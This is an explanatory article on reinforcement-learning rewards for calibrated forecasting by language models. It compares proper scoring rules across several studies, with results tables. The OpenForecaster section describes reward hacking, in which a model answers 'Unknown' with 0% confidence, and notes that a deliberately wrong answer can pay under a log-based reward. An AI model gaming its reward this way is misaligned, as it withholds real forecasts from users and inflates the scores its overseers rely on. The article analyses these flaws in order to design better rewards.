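*SanSi* (2026) fixes this by subtracting from the reward the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer. "Yes" then earns 0.6 − p on average and "no" earns 0.4 − (1 − p) = p − 0.6. The two are equal only at p = 0.6, so training stops moving p there. On average, this reward moves the model in the same direction as the Brier score.

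Many models instead give an answer and state their confidence in it separately. A reward for correct answers is the same whatever confidence the model states, so it does not correct confidence that is too high or too low. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

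| Reward | Answers right | Calibration error | Brier score of the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Right answer plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

A model that claimed 100% confidence every time and was right 63% of the time would score 0.37 on both measures, so the first model seems to have done nearly that. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have ranked the first model slightly ahead.

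### One model, five rewards

The best forecast under any proper scoring rule is the true probability. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of rule still matters in training. They trained GPT-OSS-120B five separate times, changing only the reward. They used 7,076 yes/no questions about news events for training and 965 for testing.

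Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score and two "beta" scores. The five rules differ in how heavily they weight errors at different probabilities. The Brier score weights errors equally at all probabilities. The log score's weight at a probability t is proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), which is largest near 0% and 100%. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to those near 50%. The second column below gives each rule's weight at 10% divided by its weight at 50%, calculated from the formulas.

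| Reward | Relative weight at 10% | Brier score | Calibration error | Log score | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 0.1861 | 0.110 | −0.559 | 663 |
| Brier | 1 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | −0.519 | 1,089 |
| Log | 2.8 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | −0.513 | 454 |
| Spherical | 0.5 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | −0.527 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 12 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | −0.522 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0008 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | −0.554 | 2,692 |

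All five rewards improved the Brier score by a statistically significant amount. Someone who gave every test question a probability of 28.5%, the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.204. The untrained model scored 9% better than that, and the model trained with the Brier reward scored 19% better.

### Why the same ideal answer taught different habits

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, all five rewards should lead to the same forecasts. But the training here lasted 200 steps of 32 questions, less than one pass through the data. A model that can't correct every error in that time will mostly correct the ones that lower its reward the most.

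Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening. Under the Brier score, forecasting either 99% or 81% reduces expected reward by 0.0081 relative to forecasting 90%, because both are nine points off. Under the log score, forecasting 99% reduces it by 0.144 and forecasting 81% by only 0.031, so the penalty for overconfidence is almost five times as large. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, deliberately designed proper rewards with asymmetric penalties like these. Their models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty.

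The weights may also explain why Beta(8,8) did poorly, leaving the calibration error close to the untrained model's. Most of the events didn't happen, so good forecasts are often low, but this rule gives almost no weight to errors at low probabilities.

Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to split each gain into three parts. The largest part, about 6% of the untrained model's Brier score for both the Brier and log rewards, came from correcting probabilities that were too high or too low on average. The model trained on the Brier reward gained another 3.7% from better use of information and 0.4% from less random variation, while the model trained on the log reward gained 1.3% from better use of information and 2.6% from less random variation. The two models had almost the same Brier score but had improved in different ways. The Brier-trained model's forecasts remained noisier,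 so it has more to gain from averaging several of them.

### What the repeated runs support

A training run depends partly on chance, so Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and log runs with three random seeds each.

| Average of three runs | Brier score | Calibration error | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward | 0.1662 | 0.066 | −0.524 |
| Log reward | 0.1651 | 0.043 | −0.513 |

The log reward now has the better Brier score too. The three runs with the Brier reward ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, so that reward's original lead of 0.0005 is too small to show that it was better. The difference in log score is more convincing, because every run with the log reward beat every run with the Brier reward. If the rewards were equally good, this would happen by chance 1 time in 20. The log reward probably improves calibration as well, although one of its runs had a calibration error of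 0.063, about the same as the Brier runs. The contrast between better information and less noise also remained.

The spherical and beta rewards had only one run each, so their places in the table are uncertain. When Turtel and colleagues scored one forecast per question instead of five, Beta(2,8) had the best Brier score. The models' outputs also differed in length by a factor of about seven, so the models used different amounts of computing power. Length alone doesn't explain the ranking, since the model that wrote the most did worst.

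Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced the questions. The company has an interest in showing that this kind of training works, but no obvious interest in which of the five rewards performs best.

### OpenForecaster: an answer and a confidence

Yes/no questions require someone to think of the event in advance. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenForecaster, a model trained on open questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Language models wrote about 52,000 of these questions from news articles. OpenForecaster replies with one answer and a probability q that it is right, and another language model checks whether the answer matches the true one.

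Rewarding only the confidence would be a mistake. A model could answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0%, which is perfectly calibrated and earns the best possible Brier reward. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. Chandak and colleagues therefore use a score that also depends on the answer:

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, −q² if it is wrong

The paper calls this a Brier score, but it runs from −1 to 1 and higher is better. If the model states confidence q in an answer that has probability r of being right, its expected score is 2rq − q². This is highest at q = r, where it equals r², so the model does best by choosing its likeliest answer and stating an honest confidence.

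The problem is that r² is tiny for hard questions. Chandak and colleagues compared this score with a reward for correctness alone and with the sum of the two. The table shows the expected value of each reward when the forecaster reports its confidence honestly.

| Chance the answer is right | Ordinary Brier reward for the confidence | OpenForecaster's score | Score plus right-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
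| 0% ("Unknown") | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | −0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.0525 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.96 |

Under their Brier score alone, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns hardly more than "Unknown", and the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. When trained on the sum of that score and a reward for right answers, it answered "Unknown" about 4% of the time, gave more right answers and had an equally good Brier score. Training on the right-answer reward alone led to a negative score, worse than that of a model that always states a confidence of 0%.

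The same fix doesn't work for the log score. If the reward is the log score plus 1 for a right answer, a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence still earns a higher reward on average than an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues point out that such a sum rewards right answers only if the scoring rule is bounded.

OpenForecaster correctly answered 33% of 302 test questions from May to August 2025. It has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but it beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on the score used to train OpenForecaster. Some larger models were more accurate, and GPT-OSS-120B did clearly better on 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus.

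An answer with a confidence is only part of a distribution. If OpenForecaster gives one candidate 60%, the other 40% might belong to a single rival or be spread over ten, and the score is the same either way. The scoring formula treats every other answer as having zero probability, which Chandak and colleagues acknowledge is "technically incorrect". The problem would be worse for quantities, which they left out of the training questions. For forecaster B, the most likely whole-dollar price for the $100 share is $102, with a probability of 5%, so giving only that price and its confidence would leave out how the other 95% is distributed.

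*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give three answers, each with its own confidence. On medical cases, this model found more of the plausible diagnoses than a model trained to give one answer at a time, but its first answer was right less often (43% against 55%).

### AlphaBet: rewarding the whole distribution

If the possible outcomes are known in advance, a model can give a probability to each. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to do this for 1,028 events from Polymarket. The model searches a news archive and forecasts each event on several dates before the event resolves. The reward for each forecast is the negative of Brier's original score, which runs from 0 to 2, with a penalty for badly formatted replies.

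On 230 later events, training cut the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. The trained model almost matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.624) but was well behind the market. Its log score was 0.40 lower than the market's, so it typically gave the actual outcome about 67% as much probability as the market did, up from 48% before training.

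Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method. Its accuracy on the same events rose slightly, to 42.8%, but its Brier score worsened to 0.765. The trained model gave a probability only for its single answer, so Ye and colleagues had to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other outcomes, which may explain part of the worse score. For example, if a forecaster gives three of eight outcomes 30%, 28% and 27% and the other five 3% each, and these probabilities are right, her expected Brier score is 0.75. If she can report only the 30%, and an evaluator gives each of the other seven outcomes 10%, it is 0.84. Ye and colleagues suggest another reason, that the model searched less than before.

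### How a training program can spoil a proper score

Many training programs divide the rewards for each question by their spread, to keep the adjustments at a similar size. This can undo the effect of a proper scoring rule. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model makes two attempts at forecasting it, 85% and 95%. The 95% attempt gets 0.02 more Brier reward if the event happens and 0.18 less if it doesn't. Since 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.1 × 0.18, the two effects cancel on average, as they should when both attempts are equally far from 90%. Dividing by the spread makes the two differences the same size. The 95% attempt then gets the higher reward nine times as often as the 85% attempt, and training pushes the model towards certainty.

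In Ye and colleagues' tests, dividing by the spread worsened the Brier score from 0.673 to 0.763 at the same stage of training, without significantly changing accuracy. More invalid replies accounted for part of that gap, but the difference remained significant when they compared only valid ones. Turtel and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues had already left out the division. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026) states that training on a proper score degrades calibration in practice, and attributes this partly to noise in single outcomes. The results without the division suggest that the damage is avoidable.

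### Reporting more than one score

A system tends to look best on the score used to train it. The effect is large when that score ignores probabilities, as with Damani and colleagues' right-answer reward. It is smaller and less consistent between systems trained on different proper scores. In Turtel and colleagues' main comparison, the Brier and log models came first on their own scores, but the spherical and beta models all lost to another model on theirs. In Ye and colleagues' tests without the division, the model trained with the Brier reward beat the one trained with the log reward on both scores.

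Even so, an evaluator who reports a single score gives an advantage to whoever trained on it. This matters more as training on the Brier score becomes more common. The company Thinking Machines already publishes a recipe, *Forecasting with RL*. A second score can also show a strength that the first one misses. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a trained 14-billion-parameter model was statistically tied with OpenAI's o1 on the Brier score but had a significantly lower calibration error.

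For yes/no questions, reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration error together takes almost no extra work, since all three use the same probabilities and outcomes. Developers should also say which reward they used. If it was the Brier score, the log score is the most useful addition, because it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.
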